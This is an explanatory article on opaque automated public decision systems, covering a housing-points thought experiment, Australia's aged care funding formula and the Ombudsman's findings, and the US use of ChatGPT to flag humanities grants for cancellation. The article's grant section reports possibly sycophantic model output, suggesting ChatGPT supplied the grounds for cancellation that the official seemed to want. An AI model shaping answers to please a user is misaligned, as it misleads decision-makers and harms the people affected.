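# Public decisions made by opaque automated systems

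## What it means for a system no one understands to decide

Public bodies use automated systems to help decide who gets care, whom to investigate and which grants to cancel. Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people who must answer for a result, or live with it, cannot easily trace how the facts of a case led to it. In Australia a formula sets the funding that an older person receives for care, and the assessor is not allowed to overrule it. In the United States officials used a language model, a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, when they cancelled humanities grants. These two technologies have little in common, and their results are hard to explain for different reasons.

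Saying that a system "decides" is shorthand, because a law or an official gives its output force. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, divides the work of a large decision system among people who set its goals, people who turn the goals into criteria, and people who apply the criteria to a case. She writes that complete automation of important decisions is uncommon and that a person usually combines the machine's output with other factors. For the person affected, a system decides when its result settles the case unless somebody steps in.

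### Points, trees and prompts

Suppose a housing office has 1,000 applicants for 100 flats. In Version A, the office publishes a points table that gives 30 points for living in temporary accommodation, 15 for a medical need, and one for each month on the waiting list. A clerk or a computer adds up each applicant's points to get a score and offers flats to the 100 applicants with the highest scores. The hundredth-highest score, say 62, is the threshold. The office could not have published the threshold in advance, because it depends on who applied.

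Version B uses a trained model instead of a points table. The office starts with its records of 8,000 households that it refused in earlier years. Each record holds 40 facts, such as income, household size and past addresses, and a note of whether the household registered as homeless within a year. The office sets aside 2,000 records for testing and runs a training procedure on the other 6,000. The procedure searches for a calculation that predicts the recorded outcome well from the facts, and the resulting calculation is the model. In this case, the model is a set of 500 small decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below a certain figure, and three answers lead to an estimate of risk. The applicant's score is the average of the 500 estimates, between 0 and 1. The 100 applicants with the highest scores get the flats.

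An official could also paste each file into a language model with an instruction, called a prompt, to rate how urgent the case is. A language model is a learned model too, but an outside company has usually trained it on general text, and the office supplies little more than the prompt and the file.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems more finely, into five classes, and separates classes only where a technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do. Hand-coded systems are written formulas like the points table, and include the benefits eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California. Learned models fall into two classes, glass-box and black-box. Experts can still inspect the logic of a glass-box model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1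 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum whose weights an auditor can read. Black-box models are hard even for experts to inspect. They include random forests, such as Version B's averaged trees. Language models belong to the fourth class, general-purpose systems. The fifth, agentic systems, consists mainly of language models that act through other software over many steps.

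How widely governments use each kind is harder to establish. Rystrøm and colleagues describe black-box models as widely deployed, general-purpose ones as spreading and agentic ones as still in their infancy, but they counted research papers rather than deployed systems. They read 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Fifty gave too little detail to identify the kind of system under study. Nineteen studied black-box models, 11 studied general-purpose systems and none studied agentic ones. In 31% of the papers, the stated motivation concerned one kind of system and the analysis another, and in 41% the conclusions were broader than the evidence supported. These rates are probably too low, because a second reader could remove a finding of imprecision but could not add one. Much of what scholars say about "AI in government" may therefore hold for risk scores and not for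 points tables or chatbots.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that other writers had often treated as one. John Danaher's blog post *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) describes each source and pairs it with a remedy.

One source of opacity is secrecy. An agency or its supplier hides how the system works, to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming it. This secrecy is a choice, so it can be undone by changing secrecy laws or by appointing auditors with access to the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, find the commercial argument especially weak for public bodies. When a government builds its own system, or pays a contractor for a bespoke one, the public has already paid for the innovation. The argument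 is stronger for a product bought off the shelf. The risk of gaming depends largely on which facts go into the score. For example, an applicant can hardly fake how long she has been on a waiting list that the agency itself keeps.

Another source of opacity is a lack of technical knowledge. If the housing office published the code of Version B, most applicants and most housing officers would still not understand how it decides. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests teaching programming in schools and training journalists to explain code in plain language, but both remedies are slow.

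Opacity also comes from the mismatch between calculation over very many variables and the way people reason, which would be a problem even for the office's own data scientist. Version B has this problem although its mathematics is simple. A tree three levels deep has seven questions and eight possible endings, so 500 trees have 3,500 questions and 4,000 endings, and each applicant's file passes through 1,500 of the questions. A person with a printout could work through one file by hand in a day or two and get the right score, but she would have very little idea why the score came out as it did. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many parts.

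In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on Burrell's scheme and call such a model inscrutable. Their modest test of understanding is whether a person can run the model in her head and say how the output would change if an input changed. They name four properties that affect whether she can. A linear model responds to each input at a steady rate. In a monotonic model, increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a low-dimensional model has few variables. The waiting-time part of Version A does well on all four, since every extra month adds one point. In Version B, a few pounds of income can move a household onto another branch, and a recent house move may raise the estimate in one tree and lower it in the next, depending on the other answers.

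Each of the three sources of opacity can occur in more than one kind of system. A points table in a locked drawer is opaque to everyone outside the office. Thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can be too complex for anyone to hold in mind, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, while Allegheny's score is learned from data and comparatively easy to read. The source matters because it determines the remedy. Publishing the code, for example, does not make 3,500 questions easier to understand. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this point about remedies from Burrell and applies it to the governance of AI.

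Philosophical Disquisitions presents redesigning the system as the only remedy for the mismatch. Researchers disagree about what would be lost. Cofone and Strandburg stress that the agency chooses its algorithm, and that a more explainable one is often only slightly less accurate. Rystrøm and colleagues consider a trade-off between flexibility and readability unavoidable, and warn that a simple model often reaches acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases. Both could be right about different data, so the housing office would have to test a simple model and the 500 trees on the same 2,000 records, and compare the errors for small groups as well as the total.

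### What an official can tell a refused applicant

Suppose an applicant in temporary accommodation, with a medical need and twelve months on the list, has 57 points under Version A. The official can tell her that the cutoff was 62, show her how her points were added up, and explain that six more months would have put her above it. If the office forgot her medical need, she can see that its 15 points are missing. She can also catch a fault in the software, which matters because the failures of the American benefits platforms typically came from wrongly coded rules.

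Under Version B, the same official can tell her that she scored 0.41 and that the threshold was 0.47. He can list the 40 facts, name the outcome the model predicts, and report that 120 of the 200 test households with the highest scores registered as homeless. But he cannot give her a short and true explanation of why she scored 0.41.

People often ask for "an explanation" of a decision without saying which of four things they want to know: the rule, meaning the whole procedure from facts to result; the cause of this result, meaning the facts about the applicant that made the difference; the justification for the rule; or the rule's record of accuracy.

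| | Points table | 500 trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | In print | On file, but too large to take in | The prompt, and little of what happens after it |
| The cause of this result | The sum and the gap to the threshold | 1,500 answers, with no short summary | A fluent paragraph that may not match the real basis |
| The justification for the rule | Whatever the council recorded when it set the points | Reasons for the choice of data and outcome, none for a particular branch | Reasons for the prompt |
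| The record of accuracy | None, unless the office follows up its decisions | Results on past cases | The supplier's general tests, unless the office runs its own |

The points table does worst on accuracy. An office can use one for decades without learning whether it identifies the households in most need, whereas anyone who trains a model normally tests it. Cofone and Strandburg emphasize this when they argue that people exaggerate technical opacity, because an agency can disclose a model's aims, training data and error rates however complex its workings are. They are right that this is a lot of information, but it is about the system as a whole and doesn't answer the refused applicant's question about her own case.

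An accuracy figure is also useful only to the extent that the recorded outcome matches the one the decision-maker cares about. Strandburg gives the example of a judge who wants to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released, when the available data may record arrests for any crime. Similarly, the housing office wants to measure need, but its records show only who came back to register as homeless, so they miss a family that moved into a grandparent's spare room.

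A clear rule can still lack a justification. Selbst and Barocas call a model nonintuitive when people can see the statistical relationship it rests on but cannot sensibly explain why that relationship holds. Their example, from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, is a marketer who chooses which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast. If Version B were reduced to one readable decision tree, and its first question was how many letters are in the applicant's street name, the official would know the rule and what caused the decision but could not justify the rule. The remaining evidence would be in the model's history: who chose the data, what they tried and rejected, and what constraints they worked under.

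When a decision follows a written formula, software can also generate the explanation. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023) proposes a method for doing this from explicitly programmed rules, with the Dutch tax authority as its case. A language model also supplies an explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such text need not reflect the basis of the decision and may persuade people anyway. They also allow that a written explanation can contain testable claims, which could make it useful to an institution even without any insight into the model's workings. If the text states that the applicant has no medical need, an official can check the file, but the text does not establish whether that claim affected the rating.

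Strandburg thinks the law requires officials to give reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. On this view, defenders of automation miss the purpose of reasons when they reply, as they often do, that nobody can see into a caseworker's mind either. The law has never expected an accurate transcript of anyone's thoughts. Whether or not government by opaque systems can be legitimate, a stated reason lets the applicant check the grounds for a decision and lets a reviewer reject them.

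### When refusals add up to a policy

The council made policy when it voted to give 15 points for a medical need, and the office decided one person's case when it refused the woman with 57 points. Under Version B, the office still refuses people one at a time, but nobody voted on how much a medical need should count. Staff chose an outcome to predict and a set of old records, and training on those records determined how a medical need affects the result.

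Many individual results amount to a policy when one rule produces them all and officials rarely depart from it. If thirty caseworkers refuse 900 people on their own judgement, the refusals may show a pattern, but they are not a policy, because no single change would undo them. In Version B, changing the model would put all 900 refusals in question. Strandburg describes automated assessment as "utterly rule-like" because a criterion that caseworkers used to apply flexibly becomes fixed once a machine assesses it. Adopting the model therefore makes a rule, even if the office records it as a software purchase.

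The content of such a policy may be visible only when its decisions are viewed together. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that declines benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule looks neutral and every refusal under it is correct, but it may shut out women on maternity leave. In the housing case, the model might give low scores to families staying with relatives, because such families seldom registered as homeless in the old records. No applicant could discover this from her own letter, but someone who compared all 900 refusals with the 100 offers might.

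Cofone and Strandburg would start from that comparison. They want agencies to disclose how errors are distributed across groups, and how many people were wrongly refused and how many wrongly accepted. An agency can disclose this without making the model easier to game. If the errors were lopsided, the agency would have to explain why and perhaps disclose more. The proposal suits Version B fairly well, except that the office can follow up the households it refused but can't learn which of the 100 it housed would otherwise have lost their homes.

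A person may therefore have a claim to an explanation of one refusal without having a claim to an explanation of the whole system, or the reverse. Karlan and Kugelberg distinguish the two in *No right to an explanation* and argue that in most cases there is no right to either, because the explanation would be superfluous, unobtainable or a poor way to get what people want from it. Strandburg is more concerned with what rulemakers lose. People who write a rule can read it before it is used and imagine the cases it would get wrong, and she does not think that inspecting the training data and test results replaces this. A councillor reading the points table could have noticed that it gives no points to a family of five living in a grandparent's spare room. With the 500-tree model, the councillor would have to think of that family first, then make up a file for it and run it through the model.

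## Aged care funding in Australia: a formula assessors may not overrule

Australia sets funding for care at home with a method that is more like the housing office's points table than its 500 trees. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and a formula converts them into a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls this a "rules-based algorithm". Yet the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called the tool a "technological black box" in October 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

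The formula was opaque because the responsible department had left part of it out of the published rules, and the rest was hard for a layperson to follow. Machine learning had little to do with the opacity. From November 2025, assessors also had no power to replace the formula's result with a different one for ongoing home care.

### From the interview to a funding level

Support at Home, the programme that pays for the care, began on 1 November 2025. Anyone who wants to join it needs an assessment first. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

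At the interview, the assessor works through the tool's questions. If the answers meet certain criteria, she also uses one or more of 11 clinical instruments, standard tests of a particular ability or problem. In a 2023 trial of the tool, assessors had a mobility index, a depression scale, two incontinence scales and several tests of memory and thinking, including one for Indigenous Australians. The assessor needs judgement at this stage to choose suitable instruments and record answers that may be vague or affected by pride.

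The formula is applied once the assessment is finished. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, described the calculation in internal papers that it later released under freedom-of-information law. The calculation has three layers. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do, the second accounts for how well her present arrangements meet her needs, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help.

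Two widows who cannot shower or cook alone get the same result from the layer for abilities. If one has a daughter who comes every morning and the other has nobody, their results differ in the layer for met needs. The layer for compounding factors can then separate people who are alike in both respects. It consists of regression equations, which are weighted sums like Allegheny County's child-welfare score. The weights probably came from data on earlier assessments rather than a committee.

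For ongoing help at home, the result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible. A separate algorithm puts each Support at Home applicant in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. An applicant can therefore be given the right level and still get help too late. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had set.

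An official called an assessment delegate still approves the care and decides its level, under sections 65 and 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024. But the Act requires the delegate to decide the level using criteria and methods that the government sets in separate rules. The department reads those rules as leaving no choice about ongoing home support, so when the formula produces level 5, the assessor must recommend level 5 and the delegate can't approve any other level.

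### How the department built the formula and locked it

In 2021 a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry with strong legal powers, recommended that Australia replace its separate aged care assessment programmes with a single one. In response, the department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool and ran a three-month trial from April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The trial was meant to collect data for refining the system of funding levels.

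The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose. Taylor Fry did not review the models the department was building from the data, and it warned the department not to rely on its opinion alone. It found that the depression scale and both incontinence scales had each been taken by fewer than 3% of the trial's 22,002 participants, or at most about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. Even a trial this large can therefore provide little evidence about people with the least common needs. Assessors had also seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

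The consultants expected the system to run alongside existing funding decisions in 2024-25, possibly with a person making the final decision. They called it prudent to operate such a system for a period "without direct funding implications" before using it in full. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They understood that the department would do substantial testing before deciding that.

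How much testing followed is in dispute. An opposition press release, David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, says the department rolled out the tool without a trial, and cites evidence from a Senate hearing. The department told the Ombudsman that it trialled the questions in 2023 and changed the algorithm in response to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25. Both accounts can be true if "trial" has a different meaning in each. But the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They did not test the formula as it applied to people in November 2025, under the new Act and with no override.

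On 31 October 2025, one day before Support at Home began, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual, which limited overrides to residential care and short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care. Assessors could no longer use an override to move someone to a different level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department presented the change as a clarification based on legal advice.

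It also prepared answers to questions it expected from assessors. It said they could not override the result for First Nations people, though they should consider culturally appropriate instruments. It answered a question about whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances by describing the three layers again. If the client, the assessor or the delegate disagreed with the result, the client or a registered supporter could ask for a review within 28 days, but it gave no option for the assessor or delegate to contest the result. A delegate who found an error in an assessment could request a correction within 42 days.

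The software kept its override function, which prompted assessors to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessors' employers, at first in what it called a "supportive and educational" way.

Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the tool's design working group, told HelloCare that the group had meant the tool to incorporate assessors' notes and adjustments. She now receives home care and says her costs have risen while her support has in effect fallen.

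### Requests for review

In the five months after 1 November 2025, the department received 989 requests to review the new tool's results, compared with 170 under the previous assessment system in all of 2024-25. The monthly rate rose about fourteenfold, from 14 to 198.

This is strong evidence of dissatisfaction but weaker evidence of error. Support at Home was new, and newspapers and politicians were attacking the tool, which would have encouraged people to complain. If assessors kept up their 2024-25 pace, they completed more than 80,000 assessments in those five months, and only about one in 80 led to a request. But many frail people with a wrong result will not write to a government department within 28 days.

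By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 reviews. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing, according to the Aged Care Guide. That leaves 65 reviews unexplained. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they are known to have either affirmed or changed. This share may not be representative of all assessments, because it covers only people who objected, and nearly as many applicants withdrew for reasons not included in the figures.

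If the rules bind reviewers as tightly as the department thinks they bind delegates, a reviewer can change a level only when an answer in the questionnaire was wrong or missing. The 132 changes would then point to faults in the interviews. Someone whose answers were all correct but whose level was still too low for her needs would have lost her review or never asked for one.

According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department attributed inappropriate results to the assessors, and the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that it had "missed the point". The department could be right in many cases. Its own advisers reported in the Council of Elders' *Meeting Communique* (2026) that inconsistent training led assessors to reach different assessments. Since the formula always gives the same result for the same interview answers, a wrong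 level must come from wrong answers or a fault in the formula. An assessor could find out which it was for a particular client by working through the calculation, but she would need the whole formula.

*Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, by medical writers at Open Forum, also questions the formula. The writers argue that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly convincing, because independent errors in a sum can also cancel out. A sharp boundary between funding levels is a more definite problem. If a level began at 50 points, a two-point mistake on one test could drop a person who should have 51 to a lower level, but would not affect the level of a person who should have 58. It is harder to answer the writers' other criticism, that they know of no studies of how well these assessments predict which services people go on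 to use or how they fare. Without such studies, nobody can say how often the formula is wrong, even when every answer entered is correct.

Results for particular illnesses may help locate errors in the formula. The advocacy group MND Australia reports in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that people with motor neurone disease have received every package level, and that one person was told the result could not change. People at different stages of the disease need different amounts of help, so the range of levels does not prove error. But the disease usually gets worse quickly, and a suitable level may be far too low three months later.

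### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026, which Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that assessors had no authority under current law to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate.

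Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. Public information did not adequately explain how the answers in an assessment led to the result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that agencies should publish the rules and algorithms they use. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

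The department's own papers show that on 19 October 2025, before the programme began, an official considered the recommendation about expert scrutiny and wrote that such scrutiny was possible because the formula was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the published rules contained the layers for abilities and for met needs, but not the regression equations for compounding factors. Without those equations, an older person could not have calculated her own level from the rules and her completed questionnaire. Twelve days later, the department told assessment organisations that section 81-10 of the rules defined the criteria for each level.

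To explain why the equations were left out, the official said the department had done the same with AN-ACC, the algorithm that classifies people in residential aged care. That precedent does not justify the choice. Fear that people would game the formula would be a weak reason, because a trained assessor checks their answers in person. People could still exaggerate somewhat, particularly about pain or mood, and a department might reasonably worry about families rehearsing their answers.

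On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts would be able to use it to reproduce assessment results. A good test for any formula of this kind is whether a competent outsider, given the published material and a hundred anonymous questionnaires, can work out the same levels. An outsider who can do this can also change one answer at a time to see how much each affects the level.

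The investigation's finding of unreasonable administration concerns how the department ran and explained the system, and would stand even if the formula were quite accurate. The investigation did not test whether the formula's results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one, so its finding is not evidence that the formula usually gets people's needs wrong.

### The case for a fixed formula

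The government defends the formula first by pointing to errors in the system it replaced, which the Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, has said allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, which is critical of the tool, concedes that this "may well be true". The Council of Elders, whose members also have complaints about the tool, acknowledges that inequity was prevalent under the earlier system. Long waits also predate the tool. In 2024-25, which ended four months before the lock, more than 4,800 people died while waiting for care that assessors had already agreed they needed, according to a television investigation cited in the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*.

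The department argues that a standard method shares out limited aged care money consistently and fairly. People with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding, whichever assessor visits. An override works against this because assessors in someone's home will find it easier to raise a level than to lower one, and will probably raise it more often for families who argue well. When the budget is fixed, every increase leaves less for people still in the queue, who have no advocate present.

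That is a serious argument for making overrides rare and difficult, but a weaker one for abolishing them. A formula treats people consistently only on the facts it takes in, and if it leaves out a need that matters, it treats everyone with that need badly. Results also vary with the interview, because assessors are unevenly trained. Under the present arrangement, an assessor who thinks a level is too low can still raise it only by recording the answers more pessimistically. If the department forbids open disagreement, some assessors may disagree in this way instead, and nobody can count how often they do.

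### Who may correct a result

In Parliament the dispute narrowed to who could change a level, and on what grounds. In February 2026 Ryan asked the minister whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", as Egan reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties later signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it although the governing Labor party voted against it. The minister then promised his own mechanism, to be developed over the winter, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The petition's organiser accuses the government of blocking the Senate's bill in the House of Representatives.

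The proposals differ mainly in how bad a result has to be before somebody may change it. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government has announced legislation to let people intervene where a level or priority is, in the words of Ageing Australia, an industry body that welcomed the plan, "clearly incorrect". It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

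The effect of the new route depends largely on what "incorrect" will mean. If the correct level is defined as the one the formula gives for accurate answers, the route will fix little besides mistakes in the questionnaire. If it means the level that meets the person's needs, reviewers will need a standard that is independent of the formula, and will in effect exercise the clinical judgement that the department removed. A man with motor neurone disease whose questionnaire is accurate, but whose level is two steps below what his assessor thinks safe, would clearly fall under the Ombudsman's test but may or may not fall under the government's wording.

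Two other inquiries could affect the outcome. The government has commissioned an independent review of both the funding and the priority calculations, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) sets out a broader inquiry, which the Senate referred to the committee in November 2025. Its terms of reference include access to services, the fees older people pay and the effects on hospitals. The committee's reporting date was 24 November 2026.

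### Opacity without machine learning

An expert with the Australian formula's equations could trace any result, which she could not usefully do with 500 decision trees, so publishing the equations would be a real and fairly inexpensive remedy here. It would help most older people only indirectly, because three layers of calculation and 11 possible instruments are too much for a family to check themselves. They would need an advocate, a doctor or software to do it for them. A plain account of which answers held a person's level down, and what would have raised it, would be more useful to them than the equations.

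The ban on overrides made the system more opaque, even though it hides no part of the formula. An assessor who may override a result has to form her own view of the case and can explain it to the client, but one who must accept the result can honestly say only that the system produced it. The department also lost a way to learn where experienced assessors thought the formula went wrong. Its software prompts for a reason with every override, and a year of those reasons, sorted by illness and by level, would have shown this. Some overrides would have been mistaken or too generous, but the department could have checked a sample against what later happened to the clients.

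Australia may soon face the same choices in disability support. While the Ombudsman was still investigating the aged care tool, Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* described the National Disability Insurance Scheme as "moving towards" computer-guided planning tools, which would generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs. Critics already call this "robo-planning". How closely these tools resemble the aged care formula will depend on whether the scheme publishes the whole calculation before issuing the first budgets, and whether planners may change budgets they think are wrong.

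## Language models in grant cuts and the drafting of regulations

In March 2025 Justin Fox, a US government official, wrote a few lines of English explaining how to sort more than a thousand grants and gave them to ChatGPT, a widely used language model. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for books, archives, documentaries and exhibitions. By 3 April the government had cancelled more than 1,400 of the grants, worth over $100 million.

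Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued, obtained his spreadsheets and questioned him under oath, so the procedure is documented from the wording of the prompt to the letters. Officials have also proposed a larger use of language models, to draft federal regulations and pick out existing ones for repeal, but there is much less public information about that work.

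### From a description to a cancellation letter

Winning an NEH grant normally takes months. Outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. Cancellations were rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could recall only "a couple", according to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the examples he remembered, the grantee had broken the grant's terms.

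In January 2025 the President ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI, a loose label for efforts to include groups that institutions have shut out or treated unfairly. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium or low for promoting DEI or related causes, or "N/A" if they saw no connection. They sent the ratings to Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh in mid-March. Neither man had previously worked in government or with humanities grants.

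Fox used ChatGPT to look for connections to DEI in the grants that staff had rated N/A. He submitted 1,162 short descriptions from a spreadsheet, each with the same prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and start with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives the full wording. Fox didn't define DEI in the prompt, and he testified that he didn't know how the model interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

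Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make a list of 1,057 grants marked "Yes" for DEI. He also marked "Yes" for the grants that staff had flagged, including some they had rated only medium or low. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained either ChatGPT's exact explanation or a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement.

Staff and ChatGPT left about 400 grants from the Biden years unflagged. Fox and Cavanaugh treated these as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. DOGE spared about 40 grants, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and of Albert Einstein.

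| Number of grants | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grants rated N/A by staff, which Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked as DEI on the merged list, by staff or by ChatGPT |
| About 400 | Grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged |
| 1,477 | Grants that DOGE cancelled |
| About 40 | Grants that DOGE spared |

The often-quoted figure of 97% is the share of active grants that DOGE cancelled (1,477 of roughly 1,517), and the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses it in that sense. It is not the rate at which ChatGPT answered yes. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 gives 91%, but that isn't the rate either, because the 1,057 includes grants that staff had flagged and Fox never submitted to the model. If the 400 or so unflagged grants were all among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered yes for about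 760, or two-thirds. This is only an estimate, and the totals on the various lists do not quite add up.

Fox sent the cancellation letters himself. They all had substantially the same text, which told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The version reproduced in the ruling mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A historian who lost her grant couldn't tell from such a letter that a spreadsheet contained a sentence about her project, so she couldn't point out that it was wrong.

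DOGE staff typed the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, on the letters. McDonald didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. An Australian assessor can't change a funding level because the government interprets its own rules as forbidding it, whereas McDonald could not save the grants even though Congress had given his office authority over them.

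### What the prompt decided

Staff had already rated these grants N/A, so every yes from ChatGPT contradicted a judgement by someone at the agency. Some of the yeses are easy to understand. One was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, and the explanation cited the event's effect on Black civil rights. Others make little sense under any interpretation of DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, and its explanation just summarised the project and ended in "#DEI". It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old anatomy books with paper flaps, saying the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald testified that this mischaracterised the grant.

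The words "relate at all" in Fox's question in effect made policy, because they covered far more projects than the relevant part of the President's order. That part told agencies to list grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities. Under Fox's wording, almost any connection to DEI was enough. A film about a massacre may relate to DEI in some loose way without providing or advancing any programme. If Fox had asked whether the main purpose of each project was to advance a DEI programme, the same model would probably have returned a much shorter list.

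Fox chose those words but didn't define "DEI", and according to the plaintiffs, the President's orders didn't define it either. ChatGPT therefore used whatever definition its training had made likely, which outsiders can only infer from its answers. In many of its explanations, ChatGPT mentioned little more than that a project concerned Jewish writers, a Black lawyer or women. The American Council of Learned Societies found no case in which ChatGPT counted a project as DEI because it was about white, male or heterosexual people. The pattern across hundreds of explanations is informative, although a brief explanation may not be the real basis for an answer.

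Fox's own view was close to that pattern. He testified that a grant about any particular minority group, whether of race, religion, gender or culture, was DEI. He used the abbreviation without defining it, which put this rule into effect without stating it. If he had circulated the rule in writing, McDonald or a government lawyer could have objected before anyone lost a grant.

Fox's earlier method was cruder but easier to examine. Before he met NEH's leaders, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This was a poor way to judge scholarship, but anyone who reads the list of words can predict which descriptions the search will find and dispute whether a word belongs on it. The prompt is shorter than the list, but readers learn less from it, because they can only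 find out whether it flags the plastics project by running it.

McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if Fox's repeated requests had signaled that he wanted grounds for cancellation, and ChatGPT had supplied them. Models tend to give users the answer they seem to want. But nobody tested whether this happened, and if about a third of the answers were no, the model wasn't agreeing every time. Fox could easily have checked by resubmitting some descriptions with a neutral question, or by asking for the best reason to think that a project had nothing to do with DEI.

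It is also unclear how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. Under DOGE's rules, a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. An unflagged grant had about a one in ten chance of survival, judging by the 40 or so that DOGE spared out of roughly 400. A "yes" from ChatGPT, meaning that a grant was related to DEI, therefore removed only a small chance of survival. For most of these projects, it supplied a reason for a cancellation that would probably have happened anyway. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs "wholesale" as the basis for more than 1,400 cancellations. That overstates ChatGPT's role, because staff ratings and the sweep of the remaining Biden-era grants account for about half the total.

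### The ruling of May 2026

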